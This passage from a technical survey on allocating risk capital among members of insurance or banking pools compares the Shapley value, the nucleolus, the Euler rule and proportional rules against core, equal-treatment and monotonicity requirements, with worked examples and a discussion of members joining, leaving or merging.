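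The proportional rule fails this test whenever proving an honest claim costs anything. For two claimants, the garment rule passes if proving a true unit of a claim costs at most ½ and proving a false one costs at least ½, and no other rule of the kind studied passes over a wider range of costs. A board can reduce the problem by calculating all the claims itself from one set of loss scenarios, although the claimants may still supply the data.

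### Keeping capital close to the losses

Dhaene, Tsanakas and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Capital Allocation Principles*, start from the idea that each unit's capital should be close to its loss. They choose the shares that solve

minimise Σ v_i × E[w_i × D((L_i − x_i) ÷ v_i)], subject to Σ x_i = K.

Here D measures the size of a deviation, v_i is unit i's part of total business volume, and w_i is a weight that averages 1 and emphasises the scenarios management cares about most. If D squares the deviation, the solution is

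x_i = E[w_i L_i] + v_i × (K − Σ E[w_j L_j]).

Each unit gets its weighted expected loss, and the units share any gap between K and the sum of those losses in proportion to their volumes v_i. This is because the average squared deviation of L_i from x_i equals the squared distance between x_i and the weighted expected loss, plus a term that doesn't depend on x_i. Moving each share in proportion to v_i therefore closes the gap with the smallest increase in the objective.

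Several familiar rules are special cases of this formula. In Example A, if all the weight for each unit goes on its own worst state, the weighted losses are 10, 10 and 100, and the gap at K = 107 is −13. The formula then gives the equal-losses split if volumes are equal, and the proportional split if they are proportional to stand-alone costs. If all the weight goes on the pool's worst state instead, the weighted losses are 3, 4 and 100, and the formula gives the Euler split.

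Dhaene and colleagues suggest that weights based on each unit's own results could suit managers' bonuses, since managers don't control how their unit's losses combine with those of other units. But they warn that such weights may give managers incentives that conflict with what is best for the whole portfolio. They don't claim that any one choice is best.

Using absolute deviations instead of squares, with equal weights on all scenarios, sends each unit of capital to the member most likely to need it. In Example A, member 3 loses at least 99 in three of the four states, member 1 loses at least 3 in three states, and member 2 loses at least 4 in three states. Covering those amounts takes 106. The remaining 1 goes to members 1 and 2, who each have a 50% chance of needing more, while member 3 has only a 25% chance. The formula for this rule gives (3.6, 4.4, 99).

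*On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves* (2026) reaches a similar result for lines of business with continuous losses over time. It minimises the sum of the lines' expected deficits, adjusted for risk aversion. When the adjustment is the same for every line, all the lines that receive any reserve have the same probability of ruin.

None of these minimisations includes the group ceilings, so contributors may reject the result. Suppose K is 111 and the weight is on the pool's worst state. With equal volumes, the formula gives (4.33, 5.33, 101.33), which charges member 3 more capital than it would need alone. Adding the ceilings as constraints and solving again gives (6, 6, 99). That split is in the core, but raising the total from 107 to 111 has lowered member 3's charge from 100 to 99.

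## Choosing which fairness requirement to give up

Keeping every group at or below its ceiling can lower a member's charge when the total rises. For example, member 3's charge fell from 100 to 99 when the total rose from 107 to 111. Some rules in the core avoid this fault, but none can avoid a broader version of it, in which the members' own risks change. A pool therefore has to give up at least one reasonable requirement, and the best one to give up depends on who the members are and what they can do.

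### Three requirements and the complaints behind them

A core allocation ensures that no group of members pays more capital than it would need on its own. Under the Shapley value for Example B, members 1 and 2 can complain that together they pay 1 more than they would need as a pair.

Equal treatment protects members from arbitrary distinctions. In Example A, the Euler rule charges members 1 and 2 amounts of 3 and 4, but both add the same amount to the capital that every group needs, so member 2 can object to the higher charge.

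Strong monotonicity requires that a member's charge not rise if the capital it adds to each possible group falls or stays the same. Balog and colleagues show how a proportional formula violates this requirement. Member 1 loses 10 in one of two states and member 2 loses 11 in the other, so the pool needs 11 in capital. If the members pay in proportion to their stand-alone costs, member 1 pays 5.24. If member 1's loss then falls to 9 while member 2's rises to 20, the pool needs 20 and member 1 pays 6.21. Member 1's charge rises by almost a fifth, even though its own risk has fallen and it still adds nothing to the capital member 2 needs. The Shapley value would have lowered its charge from 5 to 4.5.

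Strong monotonicity also implies that if a member adds exactly the same amounts in two pools, it must pay the same in both, however much the pools otherwise differ.

### Young's theorem and its extension to risk capital

Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that always allocates the full cost, treats equals equally and is strongly monotonic. Two small pools, Example B and the "even pool", show why. The even pool has three equally likely states, and in each state a different member loses 10 while the other two lose 4. In both pools, capital is the largest loss.

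| Group | Example B | Even pool |
|---|---|---|
| Any single member | 10 | 10 |
| Members 1 and 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Members 1 and 3 | 20 | 14 |
| Members 2 and 3 | 14 | 14 |
| All three | 24 | 18 |

In both pools, member 2 needs capital of 10 alone and adds 4 to the capital of any group it joins. The members of the even pool are interchangeable, so under equal treatment each pays 6. Strong monotonicity then requires member 2 to pay 6 in Example B as well. Members 1 and 3 are interchangeable there, so they share the remaining 18 equally. This gives the Shapley value, (9, 6, 9), without averaging over orders of joining.

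The general proof repeats this step. Csóka and Pintér take any table of costs and add savings to it until all the members are interchangeable. A saving that belongs to a group T lowers the cost of T and every larger group containing it by the same amount, so it doesn't change what a member outside T adds to any group. Example B and the even pool differ by one such saving, of 6, where T consists of members 1 and 3. They then remove the savings one at a time. Strong monotonicity determines the charge of every member who is outside at least one of the groups whose savings have been removed. Any members who belong to all of those groups are still interchangeable, so they divide what is left equally.

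The Shapley value is still the only rule with these three properties when only coherent risk measures are allowed. Young's theorem doesn't prove this by itself, because it covers every possible table and, as with Shapley's own axioms, other rules might qualify on the smaller set. Csóka and Pintér prove it by checking that every table used in the proof could come from a coherent measure. Adding a saving to T never destroys an acceptable split, because the members of T can keep the saving. Since the Shapley value is sometimes outside the core, no rule can combine core membership, equal treatment and strong monotonicity.

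The result also holds if the pool's total loss is certain. For this case, Csóka and Pintér cite an example Rabie published in 1981, which has five members.

### The core against strong monotonicity

Giving up equal treatment doesn't make strong monotonicity compatible with the core. In the only acceptable split of Example B, member 2 pays 4. Member 2 adds the same amounts in the even pool, so a strongly monotonic rule in the core must charge it 4 there too. If member 1 or member 3 swaps roles with member 2 in Example B, the same argument shows that the rule must also charge that member 4 in the even pool. The three charges add up to 12, but the capital required for the even pool is 18.

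Csóka and Pintér reach the same conclusion by averaging. If a rule were strongly monotonic and always in the core but favoured some members over others, an analyst could apply it under every possible renaming of the members and average the results. Averaging preserves both properties, so the averaged rule would also be strongly monotonic and always in the core. It would treat equals equally too, which is impossible because no rule has all three properties.

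Others had blamed equal treatment for the conflict between fairness requirements. Buch and Dorfleitner proved that if the Euler rule always treats equals equally, the risk measure must be linear, so pooling saves nothing. Csóka and Pintér reply that this result applies only to the Euler rule. Someone who can choose any rule gains nothing by dropping equal treatment, because they must still choose between the core and strong monotonicity.

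How much the conflict matters depends on what a charge is supposed to represent. Member 2 adds the same amounts in both pools, but its bargaining position is different. In Example B the others can save nothing without member 2, while in the even pool they could save 6 as a pair. Insurers negotiating a contract would therefore expect member 2 to get better terms in Example B. But a manager judged on a trading desk's return on capital could reasonably ask why that desk's charge should depend on whether two other desks can hedge each other.

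### A member that gains by reporting worse results

Csóka and Pintér give an example in which the conflict arises when a member changes only its own results. This makes the conflict more serious than if it arose only when other members changed. The example has five members and 19 equally likely states, and capital equals the largest loss. In their original version, every member makes a profit or breaks even in every state. Adding a fixed loss of 10 to each member in every state makes the charges positive without affecting the comparison. Only two states affect the total capital, because at least one member makes a very large gain in each of the others.

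| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in state 18 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 38 |
| Losses in state 19 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| State 19 if member 2 reports 3 more | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 39 |

At first the pool needs 38 of capital, and the only split in the core charges the members their losses in state 18. If member 2 reports a loss of 9 instead of 6 in state 19, that state becomes the worst and the pool needs 39. The only split in the core is now the last row. Member 2's larger reported loss has raised the pool's capital but reduced member 2's charge from 10 to 9.

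The group ceilings explain why no other split is possible. Five groups matter:

| Group | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| Members 3 and 5 | 17 | 17 |
| Members 1, 2 and 3 | 27 | 27 |
| Members 1, 3 and 4 | 21 | 21 |
| Members 2, 4 and 5 | 21 | 21 |
| Members 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 28 | 31 |

Each member belongs to three of these groups, so the groups' payments add up to three times the total, or 114 before the change. The ceilings also add up to 114, so every group must pay exactly its ceiling. After the change, both sums are 117.

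Member 3 pays the part of the total that the other four don't, so its payment falls from 38 − 28 = 10 to 39 − 31 = 8. Members 3 and 5 still pay 17 together, so member 5 pays 2 more. Members 2, 4 and 5 still pay 21 together, so members 2 and 4 pay 2 less between them. Under the two remaining ceilings, member 1 must then pay 3 more and members 2 and 4 must each pay 1 less. Under the Shapley value, members 1, 2, 4 and 5 would each pay 0.35 more and member 3 would pay 0.40 less.

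Every rule that picks from the core has this fault, because the core contains only one split before the change and only one after it. But the fault would be difficult to exploit, since member 2 would need to know the other members' losses in each state and the core would have to be very small. The nucleolus also avoids the problem in pools of three. De Clippel and Rozen (2020) note in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* that, with three members, the nucleolus never treats a group worse when only that group's position has improved. A member of such a capital pool therefore can't lower its nucleolus charge by reporting larger losses, because those losses can only raise the costs of groups to which it belongs.

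### Seven methods and 100,000 simulated pools

Balog and colleagues checked seven methods against the three requirements and then measured how often each method's split was in the core. Six of the methods appeared in earlier parts, and the seventh divides the capital in proportion to each member's covariance with the pool's total loss, whatever risk measure the pool uses. In Example A it gives (−8.74, −8.30, 124.04), so the small members are paid to take part and member 3 is charged about 24 more than the 100 it would need alone.

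For each simulated pool, they proceeded as follows:

1. Give each of three or four members assets worth $100 million.
2. Draw a standard deviation between 1% and 4% for each member's return, and draw random correlations between the members.
3. Simulate 1,000 returns for every member, equivalent to about four years of trading days.
4. Set each group's capital at its expected shortfall in the worst 1% of the returns.
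5. Apply the methods and check every group's ceiling.

They repeated this 100,000 times for each setting, which made the rates accurate to about 0.3%. They used normal returns and two versions of Student's t-distribution, in which extreme returns are more common. The table gives the results for normal returns and for the t-distribution with the fatter tails.

| Method | Equal treatment | Strong monotonicity | In core: 3 members, normal | 3 members, fat tails | 4 members, normal | 4 members, fat tails |
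|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to stand-alone cost | yes | no | 26.2% | 27.6% | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| Proportional to covariance | no | no | 80.8% | 57.8% | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Proportional to marginal cost | yes | no | 20.3% | 19.4% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Cost gap | yes | no | 99.8% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 95.5% |
| Euler rule | no | no | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | 59.3% | 57.1% | 39.6% | 39.1% |
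| Nucleolus | yes | no | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The 100% rates for the nucleolus and the Euler rule with its repair for ties follow from proofs. Without the repair, the Euler rule can leave the core when two states tie for worst, so Balog and colleagues list it as failing core membership in general. The rule fails equal treatment even without a tie, as in Example A.

The paper's counterexample for the cost gap method contains an error, because member 1 pays less in the pool where it also adds less. The conclusion is still correct, because the method charges member 2 an amount of 4 in Example B and 6 in the even pool, although member 2 adds the same amounts in both.

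Fat tails hardly affect how often the Shapley value is in the core, but they sharply lower the rate for the covariance rule. Basing capital on the worst 5% of returns changed the rates by at most 2 percentage points, except for the covariance rule, whose rate rose by 10 to 20 points. Adding a fourth member lowered the rate for every method that wasn't already certain to be in the core. Balog and colleagues suggest that the core may get smaller as members join.

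They conclude that the impossibility result is a practical problem. The simulations do show that the Shapley value can easily fall outside the core even in examples that were not specially constructed, but the rate of 59.3% is a poor guide to any real pool because it depends on how the correlations are drawn. Their method makes negative correlations as common as positive ones, and in half of the pools it gives the first two members a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. Pools drawn this way contain many near-duplicates and near-perfect hedges, the combination that takes the Shapley value out of the core in Example B. If the returns were normal and independent, the costs would be submodular and the Shapley value would always be in the core, apart from sampling error.

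Positive correlations alone don't guarantee this. Suppose capital is proportional to the standard deviation, and members 1, 2 and 3 have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 4. Members 1 and 3 always move together, while member 2 is independent of both. The Shapley value charges members 2 and 3 a total of 4.20, about 2% more than the 4.12 they would need as a pair. Counting the splits that fall outside the core gives this case the same weight as one in which a group pays twice its ceiling, even though a group might well stay in a pool that overcharges it by 2%. For a real pool, the largest overcharge in the members' own loss scenarios is more useful than the rate at which splits fall outside the core in random ones.

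Balog, Csóka and colleagues (2017), in *Properties and comparison of risk capital allocation methods*, extended the simulations to pools of up to nine members in 24 settings, and compared the same seven methods on ten properties. Besides the three requirements and full allocation, the list contains:

- Full domain: the method gives an answer for every pool. The covariance rule and the marginal-cost formula fail this when their denominator is zero.
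- Diversification: no member pays more than it would need alone.
- Incentive compatibility: a member doesn't gain by performing worse.
- Riskless portfolio: a member whose loss is certain pays exactly that loss.
- Covariance: changing the currency, or adding a certain amount to a member's loss, changes the charges to match.
- Decomposition invariance: a member's charge doesn't depend on how the rest of the pool is divided into units.

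A method that meets eight fairness properties isn't necessarily better than one that meets six, so choosing between them still requires judgment. Kalkbrener relied on decomposition invariance in 2005 to single out the Euler rule, but Csóka and Pintér call it a strange and strong assumption. It may still be more valuable than equal treatment to a bank that reorganises its departments every year.

### What impartial judges choose

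If the requirements can't all hold, it helps to know which ones people care about. De Clippel and Rozen asked participants at Brown University to divide money among three other people. In the main version, three randomly chosen participants answered quiz questions to fill "electronic baskets" with objects such as a left shoe or a bicycle wheel. Matching objects were worth money, so a basket could be worthless alone but valuable in combination with others. The remaining participants saw only what each combination of baskets was worth, and divided the value of all three. They earned a fixed fee for each decision, so their choices didn't affect their own pay.

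This version had 89 judges. Another 112 judged a version in which the same baskets were handed out at random, and 85 judged a story about three musicians who could perform as a duo or a trio. Each judge saw seven tables of values. De Clippel and Rozen excluded 12 of the 286 judges for dividing the money unequally even when the three recipients were interchangeable.

One of the tables has the same structure as the savings in Example B. Person 1 can earn $40 with either of the other two, who can earn nothing as a pair, and all three together also earn $40. The core gives the full $40 to person 1, as it gives the whole saving in Example B to member 2.

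| | Share of the money for person 1 |
|---|---|
| Equal split | 33% |
| Average choice, baskets from a quiz | 44% |
| Average choice, baskets at random | 46% |
| Average choice, musicians | 54% |
| Shapley value | 67% |
| Core and nucleolus | 100% |

Across all the tables, a mixture of the equal split and the Shapley value closely matched the average choices. The weight on the Shapley value was about 0.37 in both basket versions and 0.61 for the musicians. Whether the recipients had earned their baskets or received them by chance made almost no difference. In the quiz version, the mixture fit the choices of 93% of the individual judges better than the nucleolus or another egalitarian rule did.

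The judges respected equal treatment on average, but they didn't accept that someone who contributes nothing should receive nothing. In the table that tested this, the recipient who added no value got an average of $11.34 out of $60 in the quiz version. In the musician version, fewer than a third of the judges gave that person zero.

In all of these tables, a person alone has a value of zero. In a capital pool, however, the stand-alone costs are the most visible figures. In *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, d'Eon and Larson (2020) found that such figures strongly influence how people divide a reward. They asked online workers to divide 60 pieces of gold among three video game characters, and analysed the answers of 75 people in one experiment and 74 in another. Several of their tables had the same Shapley value but different stand-alone figures.

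In one table, the three characters could earn 40, 10 and 10 alone, and any pair could earn 60. The Shapley value gives them 30, 15 and 15, but 14 of the 75 people chose something close to 40, 10 and 10. When the difference between the characters came partly from what the pairs could earn, only 3 did. In every table of that experiment, at least 25 people chose an equal split. Mixtures of the equal split and the Shapley value no longer fitted well, and neither did a broader family of rules that can weight single people and pairs differently.

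Participants again tended to treat equals equally, giving two interchangeable characters the same amount in 86.7% of the divisions where the table included such a pair. They did not satisfy strong monotonicity, since anyone who did so while dividing everything and treating equals equally would have had to choose the Shapley value. They did better on a weaker requirement, that no member of a group should receive less when only that group's value rises. In two tests of this, 97.3% and 77.3% of the participants complied.

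These experiments concern rewards, and people may divide costs differently. D'Eon and Larson suggest that people might make more calculated choices if the story were about companies or losses, and one of their participants said that players of such games normally share the gold equally. The judges also had no stake in the outcome, and nobody could leave. The results therefore suggest which splits outsiders will find fair, but not which splits an insurer will accept.

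Experiments in which the parties bargain for themselves have found both equal sharing and aggressive demands. Kalisch, Milnor, Nash and Nering studied face-to-face bargaining among four to seven people in 1954. Players often shared equally, and those in a strong position seldom used it. In an experiment published in 2012, Nash, Nagel, Ockenfels and Selten had three players bargain 40 times in a row. Whoever had the power to divide the money either divided it equally or took the largest share, and aggressive demands by one player were associated with aggressive demands by the others. De Clippel and Rozen point out that such choices reflect retaliation and concern for reputation as well as a sense of fairness. The choices are therefore poor evidence of what the players consider fair, but more realistic evidence of how negotiations over a pool might go.

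### Matching the requirement to the pool

When members can leave, choosing an allocation in the core should take priority, because an insurer that would need less capital elsewhere has little reason to care about the rule's other attractive properties. The nucleolus is then a natural choice, because it also treats equals equally. Before adopting it, the pool can calculate the Shapley value and check whether it keeps every group within its ceiling, or exceeds a ceiling only by less than the cost of leaving.

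A contract could prescribe the Shapley value when it is in the core and the nucleolus when it isn't, but this combination isn't strongly monotonic. Member 2 would pay 6 in the even pool and 4 in Example B. The members will probably also have to defend a core split. If people react as the judges in the experiments did, many will regard (10, 4, 10) as too generous to member 2, even though any other split gives some group a reason to leave.

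Strong monotonicity matters more when members report their own risk or can change it, because it ensures that nobody pays less by taking more risk or exaggerating a loss. Inside a bank, where desks can't leave, this is a good argument for the Shapley value, which Scaringi and Bianchetti also prefer for other reasons.

However, strong monotonicity doesn't stop members from gaining by understating their losses. If member 2 in Example B reports a loss of 6 instead of 10 in its bad state, its stand-alone cost falls to 6 while the costs of all the larger groups stay the same, and its Shapley share falls from 6 to 4.67. Under the nucleolus it would pay 4 either way. A pool that uses the Shapley value therefore has to audit the members' figures or calculate their losses itself.

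The Euler rule and the covariance rule are risky choices when members are legally entitled to equal treatment. Balog and colleagues warn that treating equals unequally might have legal consequences, although they don't cite a law or a case. The Shapley value, the nucleolus and the cost gap method all treat equals equally, so one must still choose between the core and strong monotonicity. The legal risk also depends on what a court would regard as equal. A court that compared the losses of members 1 and 2 in Example A, instead of what they add to each group, might accept different charges.

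The case for the Euler rule depends on rejecting equal treatment as a goal. Balog argues in *Risk based capital allocation* that equal treatment isn't desirable anyway, and recommends the Euler rule with expected shortfall. This method allocates the full capital, stays in the core, charges a riskless unit correctly, is suitable for measuring return on capital and is easy to calculate. These are strong advantages for a firm that mainly wants to know which business to expand slightly. They are less persuasive to a manager who pays a third more than a colleague whose unit adds exactly the same amount to every group, as member 2 does in Example A.

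One firm may also need the charges for several purposes. *Capital Allocation in the Insurance Sector* (Balog, 2017) lists performance measurement, strategic decisions and product pricing as the main uses among insurers, and leaves the user to rank the requirements for each. An insurer could use Euler shares to compare small expansions and Shapley shares to judge managers, but it would then have two capital charges for the same unit. It would have to explain the difference to its managers and perhaps to its supervisor, since the European Union's Solvency II rules have brought the allocation process under supervisory review.

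## When members join, leave, merge or split

The comparison so far has assumed a fixed list of members. But countries join catastrophe pools years after the pools start, insurers leave or buy each other, and banks reorganise their desks. An allocation of capital that nobody opposes today can become unacceptable after such a change, and some rules give members a reason to make one.

### What a newcomer does to existing charges

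The table applies the Shapley value before and after a third member joins.

| Pool | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, members 1 and 3 | 7.5 | – | 97.5 |
| Example A, all three | 6.5 | 6.5 | 94 |
| Example B, members 1 and 2 | 7 | 7 | – |
| Example B, all three | 9 | 6 | 9 |

In Example A, both existing members gain when member 2 joins. In Example B, member 3 offers member 2 the same hedge as member 1 does. Admitting member 3 therefore raises member 1's charge from 7 to 9, so member 1 would vote against it.

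In 1990 the economist Yves Sprumont defined a population-monotonic scheme: a split for every possible membership, such that no existing member pays more when someone joins. If x_i(S) is what member i pays when the pool consists of group S, the scheme requires

x_i(T) ≤ x_i(S) whenever T contains S and i belongs to S.

The same condition means that nobody who stays pays less after someone leaves, so no member has a reason to push another out. Under the Shapley value, member 1 of Example B has a reason to push member 3 out, because its own charge would then fall by 2.

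Every split in a population-monotonic scheme is in the core. The members of any group S pay c(S) in total when they are the whole pool. None of them pays more after others join, so together they still pay at most c(S). Sprumont also proved that the Shapley value gives such a scheme when costs are submodular, so in Example A nobody's charge rises when others join, whatever the order of entry.

In Example B only one scheme works. The only acceptable split of the full pool charges member 1 its stand-alone cost of 10. Member 1 can't pay less than 10 in a smaller pool, because its charge would then rise when the pool grew, and it can't pay more, because it would need only 10 alone. So when it pools with member 2 only, it pays 10 and member 2 pays the remaining 4. The same argument applies to member 3. Member 2 gets the whole saving in every pool, although members 1 and 2 would probably divide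 it equally if they pooled without member 3.

The pool could instead freeze the charges of members 1 and 2 at 7 each and charge member 3 the full 10. Nobody would pay more than before. But members 2 and 3 would pay 17 together when they need only 14 as a pair, so they could do better by leaving together.

Any acceptable split of a three-member pool can form part of a population-monotonic scheme, but with four members there may be no such scheme, even under a coherent risk measure. In the earlier pool of four, members 1 and 3 lose 10 each in one state, and members 2 and 4 lose 10 each in another. If only members 1, 2 and 3 have joined, they need 20. Members 1 and 3 compete to hedge member 2, so the only acceptable split charges those two 10 each and member 2 nothing. Each of the four members pays nothing in one of the four possible trios, so a population-monotonic scheme would have to charge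 everyone nothing in the full pool, but that pool needs 20.

### Two rules a contract can fix in advance

Blier-Wong and Lauzier look for rules that protect existing members when costs are not submodular, which they consider the usual case. Their first rule gives each member a fixed weight and divides the cost of whatever pool forms in proportion to the weights:

x_i(S) = ξ_i × c(S) ÷ ξ(S),

where ξ_i is member i's weight and ξ(S) is the total weight of the group. Each charge moves in step with c(S) ÷ ξ(S), the cost per unit of weight. The scheme is therefore population-monotonic exactly when that cost never rises as members join. For a single newcomer, the test is whether the capital it adds per unit of its own weight is at most what the existing members already pay per unit.

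Suppose the weights are expected losses. Borch's two companies have expected claims of 10 and 20 and together need 45, or 1.5 per unit of expected claims. Lemaire added a third group with expected claims of 36, which raises the requirement by 42, or 1.17 per unit. The first company's charge falls from 19 alone to 15 with the second company and 13.2 with all three, and the second company's falls from 32 to 30 and then to 26.4. For these three groups, no member's charge rises when another joins, whatever the order of entry, although Lemaire called this way of dividing the safety margin arbitrary.

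Using expected losses as weights guarantees protection if two conditions hold. First, the pool's loss per unit of expected loss becomes less spread out with each entry. Second, the larger group is at least as tolerant of risk, relative to its weight, as the smaller one. Coherent risk measures always meet the second condition. If members measure risk by expected loss plus a multiple of variance, the second condition holds only when each member's multiple is inversely proportional to its weight.

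Fixed weights do not depend on who hedges whom. In Example B all three members have the same expected loss, so they share the capital equally. Members 1 and 2 pay 7 each as a pair and 8 each after member 3 joins, so member 2 pays more even though its hedge creates the saving.

The second rule prices each member's original loss, with extra weight on the states that are bad for the current group. If all members use the same coherent measure, this is the Euler rule, recalculated for each set of members. For other convex measures, the formula also subtracts a correction for each member's own aversion to risk. The split is always in the core of the current group, but a new member can raise an existing member's charge. In Example A, members 1 and 3 have their worst combined loss in state 3 and pay 6 and 99 respectively. After member 2 joins, state 2 is the worst and member 3 pays 100.

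The pricing rule protects everyone when all losses rise and fall together and members use measures that weight outcomes by rank, such as expected shortfall. Diversification then saves no capital, and all gains come from passing each layer of loss to the member that needs the least capital for it. A newcomer can only add to these gains, by taking on layers for which it needs less capital than the existing members do.

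For normally distributed losses and a common coherent measure, a member's charge above its expected loss is proportional to its correlation with the pool's total. Suppose members 1 and 2 have independent losses, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the pool's capital above its expected loss is one standard deviation of its total loss. Each member pays 7.07 above its expected loss. If a newcomer joins whose losses always match member 1's, member 1's charge rises to 8.94 and member 2's falls to 4.47.

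Independent losses don't guarantee protection under the pricing rule either. In one of Blier-Wong and Lauzier's counterexamples, three members face independent losses of 1, 2 and 2, each with probability ½, and capital is the average loss in the worst half of cases.

| Rule and pool | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing, members 1 and 2 | 0.50 | 2.00 | – |
| Pricing, all three | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
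| Proportional to expected loss, members 1 and 2 | 0.83 | 1.67 | – |
| Proportional to expected loss, all three | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

With only two members, member 2's loss alone determines which cases are in the worst half, so member 1 pays its average loss. In the larger pool, member 1's loss also helps determine the worst half, so its charge rises. Both rules split the larger pool's capital in the same way, but only the proportional rule does so without raising anyone's charge.

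In some pools the two rules always agree, and both protect existing members. With coherent measures, this happens when the percentage of the pool's loss that each member is expected to contribute doesn't depend on the size of the total loss. Blier-Wong and Lauzier prove this for members whose losses are statistically interchangeable, for insurers that cover different volumes of the same kind of independent claims, and for a model of a catastrophe pool in which the total severity is random and the members' percentages vary independently of it.

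Both rules use only the current members' losses, risk measures and weights, so the founders can write the formula into the contract and reapply it whenever the membership changes. The only population-monotonic scheme for Example B doesn't allow this, because members 1 and 2 would have to know about member 3 before settling their own charges. The Shapley value also needs only the current members' costs, so the two rules' advantage over it is that their conditions cover pools whose costs are not submodular. The contract alone can't guarantee protection, because each newcomer must also meet the conditions.

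### How the rules perform when losses move together or apart

Blier-Wong and Lauzier compare rules on a pool of three members, who lose 1 with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%. The members differ in caution and would need 0.393, 0.721 and 0.875 on their own. Member 1 is the least cautious, so the cheapest arrangement is for it to take on all the losses in return for payment. The table shows which rules never raise an existing member's charge under four patterns of dependence.

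| Pattern of losses | Total saving | Pricing | Proportional to expected loss | Shapley value | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.566 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| All rise and fall together | 0.464 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 opposite | 0.636 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 and 3 together, 1 opposite | 0.583 | no | no | no | no |

A fifth rule pays members only the expected value of the losses they take over. It fails in every pattern, because member 1 gets nothing for bearing the risk and is worse off than it would be alone.

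All the rules fail in the two patterns with the largest savings. Those savings come from members who hedge each other, so a newcomer can replace an existing member as someone's hedge, as in Example B. The nucleolus can fail even when costs are submodular, as in the second pattern.

A second example has five members whose losses rise and fall together. Member 5 has no losses of its own and, much like a reinsurer, can bear the most extreme losses at the lowest cost. If it joins last, the total saving rises from 2.52 to 2.67. The pricing rule gives the entire increase to the existing members. Under the Shapley value, member 5 gets 0.26, which is more than it adds, and member 2's saving falls from 0.50 to 0.32. Of the 120 orders of entry, 116 raise an existing member's Shapley charge at some stage, and in the other four the split falls outside the core at some stage.

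The pricing rule's protection leaves member 5 exactly as well off inside the pool as outside, so it has no reason to join. To attract it, the existing members would have to offer it part of the 0.15 they gain from its entry.

### Judging one entry at a time

Anthropelos, Feng and Kim (2026), in *On the Expansion of Risk Pooling*, ask the narrower question of whether the members of an existing pool will accept a particular candidate. They call the consensus strong if the existing members and the candidate all gain from the expansion, and weak if the existing members are merely willing to remain in the pool.

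Blier-Wong and Lauzier model losses as normally distributed. A group needs its expected loss plus σ² ÷ (2ι), where σ is the standard deviation of its total loss and ι is its risk tolerance, the sum of its members' tolerances. Under simple actuarial pricing, members share the second term in proportion to their tolerances. The ratio σ ÷ ι then determines who gains when someone joins. Existing members gain if the newcomer lowers the pool's ratio, and the newcomer gains if the new ratio is below its own. Weak consensus requires only that the new ratio be no higher than the ratio each existing member would have alone.

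Suppose two members and a candidate have independent losses, and each has a tolerance of 10. Each member's losses have a standard deviation of 10, and the candidate's have a standard deviation of 20. The table shows how much each saves compared with standing alone.

| | Each existing member | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Before entry | 2.50 | – |
| After entry, actuarial pricing | 1.67 | 16.67 |
| After entry, equilibrium pricing | 5.00 | 10.00 |

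Equilibrium pricing also charges members for how closely their losses follow the pool's total, so the candidate pays for the risk it brings. This agrees with the paper's finding that existing members accept very risky newcomers only under risk-adjusted equilibrium pricing. An existing member can still end up worse off under that pricing. If two members with these tolerances hedge each other perfectly and a newcomer's losses match member 1's, member 1's saving falls from 5 to 2.2.

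Weak consensus holds in the table under actuarial pricing, because a saving of 1.67 is better than none. But the two existing members could leave together and go back to saving 2.50 each. Blier-Wong and Lauzier therefore prefer to test every possible membership, since insurers and governments can work out what a smaller group would save. The narrower test is a useful first step for a pool considering one application, as long as somebody checks the group ceilings afterwards.

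### Payments while the pool is forming

Lim (2026) asks in *Stable Allocations, Unstable Payment Paths* whether members would accept their places in the Shapley value's random order of joining if they had to pay on arrival. In Lim's model, everyone must join eventually, but a randomly chosen outsider can either join immediately or let another outsider go first.

If member 1 of Example A accepts the first offer, it pays 10. If it lets another member go first and then accepts its next offer, it pays 4.75 on average, and if it waits until last, it pays 2. Lim proves that some member prefers to wait in every pool with submodular costs, unless pooling saves nothing. Submodular costs also guarantee that the Shapley value is in the core, so even when no group would reject the final split, it can happen that no member wants to go first.

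Lim's remedy is to keep an account for each member. The pool chooses a split for every possible membership and, at each entry, collects or refunds the difference between the old split and the new one. If the pool uses the Shapley value at every stage and the members of Example A join in the order 1, 3, 2, the payments are:

| Entry | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Capital added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
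| Member 1 joins | 10 | – | – | 10 |
| Member 3 joins | −2.5 | – | 97.5 | 95 |
| Member 2 joins | −1 | 6.5 | −3.5 | 2 |
| Total | 6.5 | 6.5 | 94 | 107 |

Each member's total is the same whatever order the members join in, so no one gains by waiting. The existing members only receive refunds here, because the scheme is population-monotonic. In Example B, the same method would require member 1 to pay 2 more when member 3 joins after member 2. The method therefore works in any pool that can enforce later payments, but a pool that has promised never to ask for more money needs a population-monotonic scheme.

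Lim also studies a simpler arrangement in which existing members share equally the part of each new saving that the newcomer doesn't receive. Among such plans that remove the reason to wait, Lim picks the one closest to paying on arrival. For the savings in Example B, it gives charges of (8.75, 6.5, 8.75), or about (8.57, 6.87, 8.57) if members can never be required to give back part of a saving. Both sets of charges are further from the core than the Shapley value, because members 1 and 2 together pay 15.25 or 15.43 but would need only 14 on their own. The arrangement can also reward a member who contributes nothing. If two members save 12 as a pair and a third adds no saving to any group, the third still gets 1.

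These results don't include the cost of waiting, which Lim leaves to later work. An insurer that delays joining has to hold its full stand-alone capital in the meantime, and the cost of doing so might make early entry attractive without refunds.

### Merging and splitting

Members can also change the list by merging or splitting. Under the Shapley value, members 1 and 2 of Example A pay a total of 13 when they are separate and 13.5 if they merge, so a company that owned both portfolios would save 0.5 by registering them as two members. In Example B, merging reduces the total for members 1 and 3 from 18 to 17.

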